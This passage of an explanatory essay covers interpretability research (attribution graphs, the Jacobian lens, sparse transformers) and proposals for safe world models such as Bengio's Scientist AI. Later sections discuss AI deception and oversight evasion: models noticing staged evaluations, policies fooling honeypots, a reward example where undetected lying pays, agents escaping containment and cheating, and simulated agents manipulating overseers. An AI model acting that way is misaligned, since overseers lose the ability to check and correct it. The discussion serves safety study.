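An autoencoder can find concepts, but it doesn't show how a network gets from one concept to the next. To trace those steps, Ameisen and colleagues trained a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder. Its features take the activity at one layer and predict what the network's neurons will output at that layer and all later ones. The researchers can then build a "replacement model" by substituting the features for the neurons. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features.

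From this they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind one word of output:

1. They run the original model on a prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine the earlier words that each position draws information from. They fix these patterns in the replacement model.
2. They add "error nodes" to make up any difference between the two models' activity. For this prompt, the replacement model now gives exactly the original's output.
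3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. A feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.
4. They remove the features with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.
5. They group features with similar meanings by hand, then change those features in the original model to see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

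In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote the word "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to "Austin", the kind a memorised link would produce, so the model used both routes.

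The researchers then tested the longer path. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". They had chosen their labels before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. In another case the model wrote a rhyming couplet, and features for "rabbit", the last word of the second line, were active before it had written any of that line. This is a small example of people reading a model's plan in advance, although the researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined.

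Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the cases they published are a biased sample.

Some of the gaps come from the replacement model. On prompts where a small 18-layer model predicted the next word correctly but not very confidently, its best replacement model, run without error nodes, chose the same word 50% of the time. For an obfuscated request for malware, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why Claude refused.

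Fixing the attention patterns can also hide how the model chooses an answer. When Claude correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B but omitted how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases like this in which their graphs were "essentially useless".

The features can also be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completed with the word "during" but found no feature that was active for all twelve. The features became narrower as the transcoder got larger. The graphs also include only active features, so they omit any feature that matters because it is inactive, such as one that would have made the model decline to answer.

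### A correct explanation need not be simple

Researchers have done much better with small networks. In one standard exercise, a network learns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the complete method that small transformers learned for this task. The networks turned numbers into angles and added the angles.

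*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) lists the steps. For numbers *a* and *b* and a frequency ω, the network finds the sines and cosines of ω*a* and ω*b*. It combines them using the identity

cos ω(*a* + *b*) = cos ω*a* cos ω*b* − sin ω*a* sin ω*b*

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos ω(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is correct.

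On a twelve-hour clock with ω at 30°, 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Their sum, 420°, is equivalent to 60°, or two o'clock. The correct answer scores 1, but one o'clock and three o'clock both score 0.87, so a small error could change the result. Adding the scores from a second frequency, 150°, brings the correct answer's total to 2, while no other answer totals more than 1. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied used three to eight frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

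Nanda and colleagues confirmed the method by removing particular frequencies and measuring the effect. Understanding the method also let them explain "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, seemingly abruptly, starts to get new ones right. The trigonometric mechanism had been growing gradually before the sudden change, which came when training removed the memorised answers.

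A programmer would write the whole calculation as `(a + b) % 12`. The trigonometric account of the network is correct, and researchers have tested it thoroughly, but it is much harder to follow than that line of code. Better tools can make an explanation more accurate, but it will still be complicated if what the network does is complicated.

This is a real advantage of readable code, but the example exaggerates it because clock arithmetic needs no knowledge of the world. Nobody has a one-line program for recognising cats, and a program with five million lines and a million meaningless variable names would not be much easier to read than a network that did the same job.

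The result doesn't automatically carry over to other networks either. Researchers who changed the training settings found that networks learned qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums, although *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that these are versions of a single, more abstract method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that adds numbers presented as pictures.

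### Do accurate predictors contain world models?

The best-known early evidence that a network can form a world model without instructions to do so comes from an experiment with the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves and never showed it a board. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to work out from the network's activity which squares held black or white discs, and the probes mostly succeeded. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to suit it.

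Li's team needed fairly complex probes to read the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that much simpler probes worked once they had guessed the right categories and labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", according to whose turn it was, instead of black or white.

A probe can also find information that a network hardly uses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore tested what networks do when they learn a new task. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it accurately predicted the positions of planets, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet. A few examples should have been enough if it had already learned Newton's laws, but it predicted the forces poorly. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions and found a nonsensical law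 of gravity, which was different for each sample of solar systems.

They tested Othello networks in a similar way. They gave each board position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained the networks on a few examples, and looked at their answers for other games. A network that relied on the board would give the same answer for any two sequences of moves that led to the same position. Instead, the networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next. This grouping is enough to predict legal moves, but it leaves out information about the board, because different positions can allow the same moves. Li's result could still be right, since a network may represent the board but make little use of it when learning something new.

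In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure with orbits to how Vafa's team had set up the problem. That team's transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Even after 20 billion training tokens, it had only a rough internal map of space, and calculating gravity requires distances. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors.

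The network then predicted orbits well, but what it learned depended on how much of the orbit it could see. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Johannes Kepler might have. With only the most recent positions, it represented the force, as Newton did. The equation for a small step in time shows why:

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(Δ*t*)²

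Here *r* is the planet's position and *a* is its acceleration due to gravity. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse, so it has to compute *a*.

So engineers can influence which world model a network learns through simple design choices, without writing the laws of physics into it. But Liu and colleagues could tell whether a network had learned ellipses or forces because they already knew both theories. A technician examining the household robot's network would often have no list of candidate theories to test.

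Most interpretability software also assumes a language model, which has no separate step for taking an action and predicting its result. In *One Lens, Many Worlds*, Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) released WorldModelLens, a tool for other designs. Every world model connected to it must supply the same four functions, including one that encodes an observation and one that advances to the next state, so researchers can write an analysis once and use it on many models. They can also change a value inside a model and rerun its prediction. For example, the technician could delete the robot's representation of the cat and check whether the robot still predicted trouble from putting the basket on the chair.

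So far, Challagundla and colleagues have demonstrated the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA, which predicts hidden parts of images. I-JEPA takes no actions, so the demonstration doesn't test the feature that matters most here.

### Networks trained to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained networks to be less tangled from the start, instead of untangling them afterwards. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights were nonzero. The models learned to predict Python code.

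The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as ending a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. For each task, they removed as many parts of the network as they could without hurting its performance on that task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks needed only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit becomes active for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value. The network then outputs the matching closing mark.

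Another circuit determines whether the network closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute this average, and correctly predicted that the network would then close too few brackets. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

The readable networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as ordinary networks of the same ability. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, a readable equivalent would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Gao and colleagues think such networks are unlikely ever to match the leading models, and they had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and then check whether larger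 models contain the same patterns.

These results offer some support for Forch's hope. The brain's 100 trillion synapses connect only about one in 100 million possible pairs of neurons, so a brain-like system might have sparse connections too. But sparse connections alone don't make a brain readable, and nobody has tested whether they would make a brain-like learner easier to interpret.

### Words that a model might say

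In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a quicker way to look inside a language model, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how small changes in the activity at one layer affect the activity at the final layer, for the current word and later ones. Averaging this over 1,000 prompts gave them a matrix *J* for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores for an activity *h* are

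scores = *UJh*

where *U* is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activity into a score for every word it knows. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity makes the model more likely to say, either now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens.

In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens gave "nine" and then "seven" at successive layers, though the model wrote neither. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens gave "Soccer" just before the model answered. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

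They also split the model's representations of concepts into the part that the lens could read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6–7% of a typical representation's variance. Swapping it for another concept's readable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, whereas swapping the rest did so in only 5%. When the researchers suppressed the readable part, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

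About 25 of these words are meaningfully active at a time, close to Forch's guess of far fewer than a hundred high-level states. His guess was about a brain-like world model, and the figure of 25 depends on the threshold for counting a word as active. Still, this result is the best evidence so far for something like his intuition. It also suggests that people could follow some of a system's reasoning without labelling all ten million nodes in Byrnes's example.

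The readable words never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity, though, and some of the rest clearly affects what the model writes. When the model had to continue a story set in the past, it used the right tense, but the word "past" didn't appear in the lens unless the researchers had asked when the events happened. The basic lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. If a brain-like AGI invented a concept that people had no word for, this lens could at best show some related words.

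The lens is already useful for safety testing. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared when a model was in a staged evaluation, and removing them could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, although *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example with an open model.

### Would AI labour help more with networks than with animals?

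In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe each of the 307,200 neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each description to predict when the neuron would be active, and the researchers scored the predictions against the neuron's real activity. GPT-4 produced the descriptions quickly, but most were poor, and only a little over 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

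Gao and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to automation is a lack of suitable parts to label, and newer evidence fits this. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports a pipeline for explaining single weights. The pipeline worked for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models, but not for those in ordinary networks. If Gao and colleagues are right, better AI labellers would help less with today's leading models than with networks designed to be readable.

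AI should speed up experiments on networks more than experiments on animals, because software can carry out every step of a network experiment. An AI can write the code, alter a feature, run the model on thousands of prompts and compare the results with its prediction. In an animal experiment, researchers still have to wait for a mouse to recover from surgery and learn the task.

Suppose a network experiment takes ten days, nine for programming and analysis and one for computing. A mouse experiment takes 100 days, 40 for planning and analysis and 60 for work with the animals. If AI makes the programming, planning and analysis ten times faster, the network experiment takes 1.9 days, a speedup of about five times, and the mouse experiment takes 64 days, a speedup of about one and a half times. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the difference directly.

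AI labour gives interpretability a less clear advantage over reverse-engineering the brain than it might seem. It would also speed up much of the search for the cortex's algorithm, since researchers can propose a learning rule, simulate it and see whether it learns, all in software. An engineer who only wants a capable machine doesn't need to confirm the rule in a mouse. AI also helps companies build new models faster, which gives interpretability researchers more to explain.

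### What remains unexplained in frontier models

Anthropic traced the circuits of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model at the time, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. Each attribution graph explains one token of output on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues usually needed one to two hours to understand a graph, not counting further tests. A model may write 10,000 tokens on a long task, and at that rate one person would need five to ten working years to understand the graphs for all of them, even if the method succeeded every time.

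Researchers still lack a general account of what determines which earlier information these models attend to, or of the computation currently hidden in error nodes. They can't reliably list everything a model represents. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem with their method would be only modest evidence that a model was safe, because the method could easily have missed the computation that mattered.

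Better tools may break down the unexplained part into mechanisms like the ones for Dallas and for quotation marks. Gao and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, even a complete explanation might be too complicated for anyone to use.

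## Can a world model be used without creating a dangerous agent?

A world model only makes predictions, and the danger comes from whatever uses them to choose actions. Several researchers have therefore proposed keeping the model and removing or replacing the part that chooses. Whether this works depends on how much ability the system loses as a result. If people do need an agent, it also matters whether learning the way the brain does would make it care about them.

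### Brain-like perception with classical planning

Forch's plan, from the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, has four steps:

1. Engineers train a system to perceive the world as robustly as a person does. It learns mainly by predicting its own sensory input, while RL directs it towards interesting things.
2. They discard the part that learned to choose actions and keep the world model.
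3. A hand-written planner searches the model for actions that achieve a goal people have set.
4. Anyone who wants to use a learned policy instead first runs it many times inside the world model, and throws it away if it looks suspicious.

Suppose the household robot has to take a laundry basket to the bedroom. If it chooses among ten motor commands 50 times a second for 30 seconds, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences, which no planner could search. If the world model represents states such as "the door is open", the job might take six steps with ten options each, which gives a million possible sequences. A rule that keeps only the three most promising options at each step would leave 729. This is why Forch thinks the hard part is finding good abstractions.

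However, AlphaZero, Forch's example of planning that already works, gets its rule for picking promising options from a neural network that learned through RL to suggest moves and judge positions. Without that network, the search would be far weaker. Some of what he discards in the second step may therefore return in the third as learned judgements about which states are worth exploring, and people would have to check those too.

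A hand-written planner can also be ruthless. Byrnes puts planning with a world model in the same class as RL, because both look for actions that maximise an objective by any available means. If the robot's objective includes the laundry but not the cat's safety, the planner will put the basket on the cat whenever that is quicker. The advantage over a learned policy is that people wrote the objective and can read it, and they can limit how far ahead the planner looks.

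Searching for the best plan also tends to favour plans that the world model overrates. Suppose the robot compares 1,000 equally good plans and misjudges each by a random amount, typically about one point. The plan that looks best will seem about 3.2 points better than it is. With a million plans, the error grows to about 4.9 points. A reader of Byrnes's post raised this problem, known as the optimiser's curse, but was somewhat reassured because engineers have to solve it to make any planner work in reality, and the same techniques might help to keep a planner's goals from going wrong.

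Forch's first step is itself risky because it may involve training the whole system with RL, which would create an agent, even if that agent is later discarded. Byrnes wants researchers to develop an easy-to-use, very secure testing environment, partly because an AGI might thrash about or plan against its developers while it is still learning.

### What clean rollouts can prove

Each simulated run of a policy inside the world model is a rollout. If every rollout has the same independent probability *p* of catastrophe, the chance that *n* rollouts all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest risk that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

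(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Forch thought a useful model for a self-driving car would need to predict reliably over 30 seconds, so the table uses rollouts of that length.

| Clean rollouts | Highest risk per rollout not ruled out | Simulated driving time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 50 minutes |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3.5 days |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 2.9 years |
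| 960 million | 1 in 320 million | about 900 years |

The test in the last row is roughly what it would take to show that a car is no deadlier than American drivers, who have about one road death per 80 million miles. Each rollout covers a quarter of a mile at 30 miles an hour. A thousand simulators running at ten times normal speed would finish the test in about a month, so a large company could afford it.

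The test's assumptions are harder to satisfy. Rollouts measure risk only in the model, so if the model doesn't represent black ice, a car that skids once in 10,000 real journeys could pass all 3 million simulated ones. People or software also have to recognise the harm. If they notice only a tenth of the catastrophes, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 30/*n*, and if they never notice a certain kind, no number of rollouts will rule it out. Collisions are easy to recognise when the model labels the positions of cars and pedestrians. Harm is much harder to recognise in Byrnes's example of a plan made of thousands of unlabelled nodes, because a simulated massacre would look like any other list of numbers.

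The policy also has to behave in the simulation as it would in the world. Forch suggested honeypots, situations designed to tempt a dishonest policy into revealing itself. Byrnes doubts that these would fool a smart AI, which could behave well until it saw something the simulation never contains, such as next year's news. Anthropic's researchers found with their Jacobian lens that language models already sometimes represent that they are in a staged evaluation.

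A clean record is also less reassuring when dangerous policies are common. Suppose 99% of the policies training produces are dangerous, and screening catches 99% of those while passing every safe one. Of 10,000 policies, all 100 safe ones pass, along with 99 of the 9,900 dangerous ones, so nearly half the policies that pass are dangerous.

Byrnes thinks scheming will be the normal result of the way companies train superintelligence. He expects good interpretability tools to detect it, but he argues that if developers then delete the system and train another in the same way, they will get the same result. If they instead train the system to stop setting off the detector, they may teach it to hide its thoughts. Screening by rollouts has the same weakness, since it can reject bad policies but doesn't produce good ones.

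A policy that keeps learning after it passes its tests also needs further tests. Byrnes has considered letting a saved copy of the earlier system veto some of the later one's decisions. He thinks this is reasonable, but the later system might trick the earlier one, or the earlier one might wrongly block decisions that are improvements.

### Would the safe version be useful enough?

Byrnes's main objection is that Forch's plan gives up the abilities that matter most. He argues that people need RL to use their expertise as well as to acquire it. Each legal case differs a little from those a lawyer has seen, and a mathematician needs practice with a concept he invented yesterday.

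Another reader suggested that obsessive note-taking might be enough for a frozen world model with a planner. In reply, Byrnes imagined a series of competent adults, living a century before linear algebra, who each work for an hour and leave notes for the next. He thinks they would never invent the subject, however good the notes, because it takes much longer than an hour to get used to matrices and eigenvectors and start building on them. The frozen model and its planner would be in a similar position. This is a thought experiment, and neither of them could point to a close test of it.

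Companies would also have a commercial incentive to build agents. Byrnes notes that Jeff Bezos earned about $250 billion, so a hundred AIs with his abilities could in principle earn $25 trillion over 20 years. This estimate is too simple because the AIs would compete with one another, but even a tenth of that sum would be enormous. To earn that kind of money, the AIs would have to act on their own and keep learning, so Byrnes expects companies that pause for human review to lose.

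Forch answered that no company could skip the world model, because an agent acting in the real world without robust perception would do too much damage, even to its owner, to be a sound business. He also defended limited uses such as driving. If all vehicles went rogue at once, he thought, civilisation would probably end but the human species would narrowly survive.

For the more powerful systems, Forch preferred a political solution. He pointed out that in Byrnes's scenario, others will copy the safe recipe only if whoever solves the safety problem is also faster than everyone else. Forch would instead try to persuade people that human-level AI could give them all the nice things they need, and that they should collectively ban research on superintelligence.

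But such a ban would be hard to design if, as Byrnes estimates, human-level AI is at most a year or two from superintelligence. It would have to restrict how many copies of a human-level AI people could run and how the copies shared what they learned, or else cover human-level AI too. Byrnes generally stays out of the debate about pausing AI because he doesn't expect it to make much difference, but he says he would favour a pause if he had to pick a side.

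Forch's plan is most convincing for driving, where the planner looks only seconds ahead and engineers can define most of the harm in advance. It helps much less with inventing technologies or running companies, the uses that worry Byrnes.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposes to remove the planner as well. His "Scientist AI" would answer questions about the world without trying to change it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a world model that generates causal theories to explain the data, and an inference system that combines their predictions:

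*P*(answer | question, data) = Σ *P*(answer | question, theory) × *P*(theory | data)

The sum runs over all the theories. Suppose one theory of why a glass is wobbling has a probability of 70% and predicts that the glass will certainly fall. Another has a probability of 30% and gives the glass a 20% chance of falling. The probability that the glass will fall is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 76%. The system can only compute probabilities, so it lacks the goals that an agent needs and the means to act on them.

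The 2026 version has two main safeguards. One concerns what the system, now called the Predictor, learns from human text. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company's statement that its product is safe. The training data records only that the company made the statement, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true. Suppose 80% of such products are safe, and companies claim safety for 99% of the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones. The statement then raises the probability that the product is safe from 80% to only about 81.5%. The Predictor should likewise treat people's goals as facts about those people to be explained, without adopting them.

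The other safeguard, consequence invariance, means training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause. For example, a bank might have a 10% chance of failing if nobody raises the alarm, but a 99% chance if a trusted forecaster predicts failure. A forecast of 10% would have an average squared error of 0.09, while a forecast of 99% would have an error of about 0.01. If developers published each forecast and rewarded the forecaster for its accuracy, they would teach the forecaster to cause bank failures.

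*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) presents the formal argument. Its central result, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), is that under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in its training pushes it towards that.

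Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*, a Romanian article about an interview he gave to Fortune in early 2026, says that three years earlier he had felt desperate and had no idea how to solve the problem, but that he was now very confident people could build AI without hidden goals. The formal argument, published that June, is specific enough for others to check, but it doesn't show whether a large network, which can only approximate the probabilities in the equation, would meet the argument's conditions in practice.

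An important advantage of Scientist AI over Forch's plan is that people could ask the Predictor in ordinary language whether an action would kill anyone, without first finding the nodes for people and death. But they would be trusting its answers instead of reading the model, so the approach relies heavily on the argument that the Predictor would be honest.

The Predictor could also supervise other systems. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the likely consequences. LawZero would leave actions to separate code that people can audit, with a guardrail that withholds any answer whose estimated risk is too high. This automatic check avoids the slow human review that Byrnes objected to. But the risk limit would have to be strict. If the guardrail allowed a 1-in-10,000 risk of harm per action, an agent taking 1,000 actions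 a day at that limit would cause harm about once every ten days.

The guarantees cover the Predictor itself, but *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that someone could still use it as part of an agent. A company could ask it which of a million plans would make the most money, then carry out that plan. The Predictor would then be the world model of a ruthless planner, with all the problems of Forch's third step. A Predictor without goals may also be less inventive than its rivals. Scientists have to decide which ideas to pursue, and Byrnes's argument about expertise suggests that a machine may need RL to learn to do this well.

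### The agents inside the model

Even a system built only to predict has to predict people, who are agents. A reader of Ruthenis's agenda, which aims for a readable world model with no agent attached, considered this a fundamental problem. Many events happen because someone wanted them to, so a good model must represent what people want and how they plan. If it simulates a clever enough person in enough detail, that person might suspect they are in a simulation and try to influence whoever is watching.

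Suppose the technicians ask the model what a brilliant engineer in 2040 would advise them to build. The model simulates the engineer, who works out why someone might be running the simulation and gives advice that serves the engineer's own goals. If the technicians follow that advice, they serve the goals of an agent inside the world model, even though the model has no goals of its own. The reader thought that interpretability tools would help catch such cases, but that anything close to a guarantee would require solving how to align an AI's values, which Ruthenis hoped to avoid.

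Ruthenis agreed that this is one of the main ways his plan could fail, but was optimistic about handling it. He wants a model that reasons with abstractions instead of simulating everything in detail. People can work out that ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on adds up to 1 without adding infinitely many terms. In the same way, a model might predict the outcome of a situation without simulating everyone involved in detail. For example, the household robot can predict that a toddler will reach for a biscuit without creating a simulated agent that could plot against it.

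He also suggested limiting the agent's output. A sealed computer could contain an agent but display only mathematical proofs that separate software had already checked, so the agent could communicate only by providing a proof or withholding it. Scientist AI would have a somewhat similar restriction. A probability rounded to the nearest per cent has 101 possible values and can carry at most 6.7 bits of information, far less than a page of advice. But a thousand such answers could carry about 6,700 bits, so the restriction weakens as people ask more questions.

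Engineers could also limit the training data to a subject such as physics or biology. The reader agreed that this would be safer but noted that people still choose which observations to record, and that living things are part of both subjects. Removing every trace of agents might make the model unreliable. Ruthenis had considered hiding these traces by mixing in synthetic data, which he thought might be possible for mathematics but probably not for physics or biology. In any case, he thought it would be a bad idea to get into a contest with a superintelligent agent inside the model, and wanted to prevent such an agent from arising.

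These defences work best for the narrowest questions. A model that predicts how a protein folds probably doesn't need to represent anyone's plans, but one that predicts the effects of a new law has to represent the plans of millions of people. The danger also depends on how detailed the simulations are, which can't be measured yet because nobody has built the kind of model Ruthenis describes.

### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

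If companies insist on building agents, the remaining hope is that a brain-like agent would share people's values as well as their concepts. Byrnes thinks it would not, unless someone works out how to make it. He begins by noting that an AI able to found and run companies for years could not be choosing its actions at random. Something must explain how it finds the few actions that work, and he thinks only two explanations are practical.

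One is imitation. A language model learns to predict what people write and then writes it, so it picks up ordinary human decency along with human skills. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the system searches for actions that will bring about particular outcomes. RL and planning both work this way, and brain-like AGI would use both.

Such a search takes advantage of any gap between what the designers wanted and what they rewarded. Suppose developers give an AI 10 points for an honest report, 12 for a flattering lie that nobody detects, and −20 for a lie that they catch. If the probability of getting caught is *q*, the average reward for lying is

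12(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 12 − 32*q*

This exceeds 10 whenever *q* is below about 6%. The developers have taught that getting caught is bad, although they meant to teach that lying is. A penalty of 200 points would lower the threshold to about 1% without removing it.

Small versions of this problem are common. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind collected examples in 2020, including a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the block over. These examples show that RL agents exploit badly written rewards, but it might still be possible to write a good one.

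In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described more serious cases from that year, in which agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. The agents were based on language models, which had learned from human text, so imitating people evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour once developers also train for results. The incidents fit Byrnes's general argument but are harder to reconcile with his remark that February that language models seemed basically safe.

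Several readers of his post were more hopeful about those models. One gave better than even odds that developers could keep an AI's character good by continuing to train it on good behaviour while it learned new things. Byrnes doubts that this would survive centuries' worth of independent discovery. A system that keeps learning needs a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks this amounts to an objective that would eventually outweigh everything it had learned from people. He said he would be confused and have to rethink if a company trained a model by RL from random weights, with no human text, and it turned out not to be ruthless.

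People learn from reward and make plans, yet most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to the social instincts that evolution built into the human reward function. One reader argued instead that people behave well mostly because of incentives. Byrnes asked him to imagine a mother alone in a snowstorm with her dying adult daughter, where nobody would ever know what the mother did. He predicted that more than 90% of mothers would comfort the daughter. The reader accepted that people care about others, but thought such feelings are usually weak compared with other incentives.

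Human-like concepts don't guarantee human goals. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes suggests that 1,000 brain-like systems with 1,000 different reward functions could develop very different sets of desires. They might behave alike for a while, because money and influence are useful for almost any goal.

### How innate drives attach to learned concepts

Writing a better reward function is difficult because the concepts that matter don't exist when learning begins. Adam Marblestone, in Asterisk, describes someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire and feels ashamed. The feeling comes from the largely innate steering subsystem, which has no concept of a scientist and no innate connection to the neurons that later represent one.

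Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one watches activity in the learned model and tries to predict one particular signal from the steering subsystem, such as laughter, goosebumps or crying. It keeps the inputs that help and weakens those that don't. A simple rule for this is

*w* ← *w* + ½(*s* − prediction) × *x*

where *x* is the activity of an input, *w* is its weight, and *s* is the innate signal. The prediction is the sum of *w* × *x* over all the inputs. Suppose a baby laughs when someone tickles it, always in the kitchen, but also spends time in the kitchen without anyone tickling it:

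| Experience | Innate laughter signal | Prediction beforehand | Weight of "tickling" afterwards | Weight of "kitchen" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickling in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tickling in the kitchen | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Kitchen alone | 0 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

With more experience, the weights approach 1 and 0, and the baby may start to laugh when it sees someone about to tickle it. Marblestone explains how this could develop into adult humour. The innate circuit responds to mild signs of danger when the animal is basically safe, and as the child learns about embarrassment and confusion, the same Thought Assessor can attach laughter to jokes.

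Some findings from animals make the idea plausible. Researchers have found circuits for laughter-like calls in tickled rats, and Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated mice seek company. The most relevant evidence may come from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it, and its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. When the bird sings to a potential mate, these error signals are suppressed. So a reward signal can depend on what an animal has learned and on its social situation. These findings don't show that brains contain the hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors that Byrnes expects.

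If Byrnes is right, brains solve a limited interpretability problem by training detectors for the few things that matter to the steering subsystem and ignoring the rest of the learned model. Engineers could try the same with an AI, but the detectors might fail in unfamiliar cases. Byrnes gives the example of talking a religious believer out of belief in a god who doesn't exist. Some of what people associate with helpfulness suggests that this would be helpful, and some suggests the opposite. He has no good solution for cases where a concept's usual associations conflict.

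### Sympathy and approval

Much of Byrnes's recent work is on the specific rewards behind human kindness. In a 2024 sketch, he proposed that innate circuits detect faces and voices, and that a Thought Assessor learns from them to recognise when a person is thinking about someone else. Imagining that other person's pain briefly produces some of the same bodily reactions as feeling it. The steering subsystem can then treat the reaction as information about the other person and issue a reward or a penalty.

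Two posts from 2025 describe the results. "Sympathy reward" makes people enjoy thinking about a friend's happiness and dislike thinking about a friend's misery. "Approval reward" makes people enjoy the thought that others feel good about them. Byrnes thinks approval reward accounts for much of people's pride, concern for status and willingness to follow norms. Because it responds to imagined approval, it can keep people honest even when nobody is watching.

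The sympathy and approval rewards also have undesirable effects. Suppose a passer-by loses 3 points for thinking about a beggar's distress, 2 for helping, and none for looking away. Helping and looking away both end the unpleasant thought, so sympathy alone teaches the passer-by to look away. People can also escape the discomfort by persuading themselves that the sufferer doesn't count. An AI that found human happiness rewarding might look for a different shortcut, such as drugging people by force. Approval could counteract some of this, since other people would object, but people also seek approval by flattering others and joining in cruelty towards outsiders.

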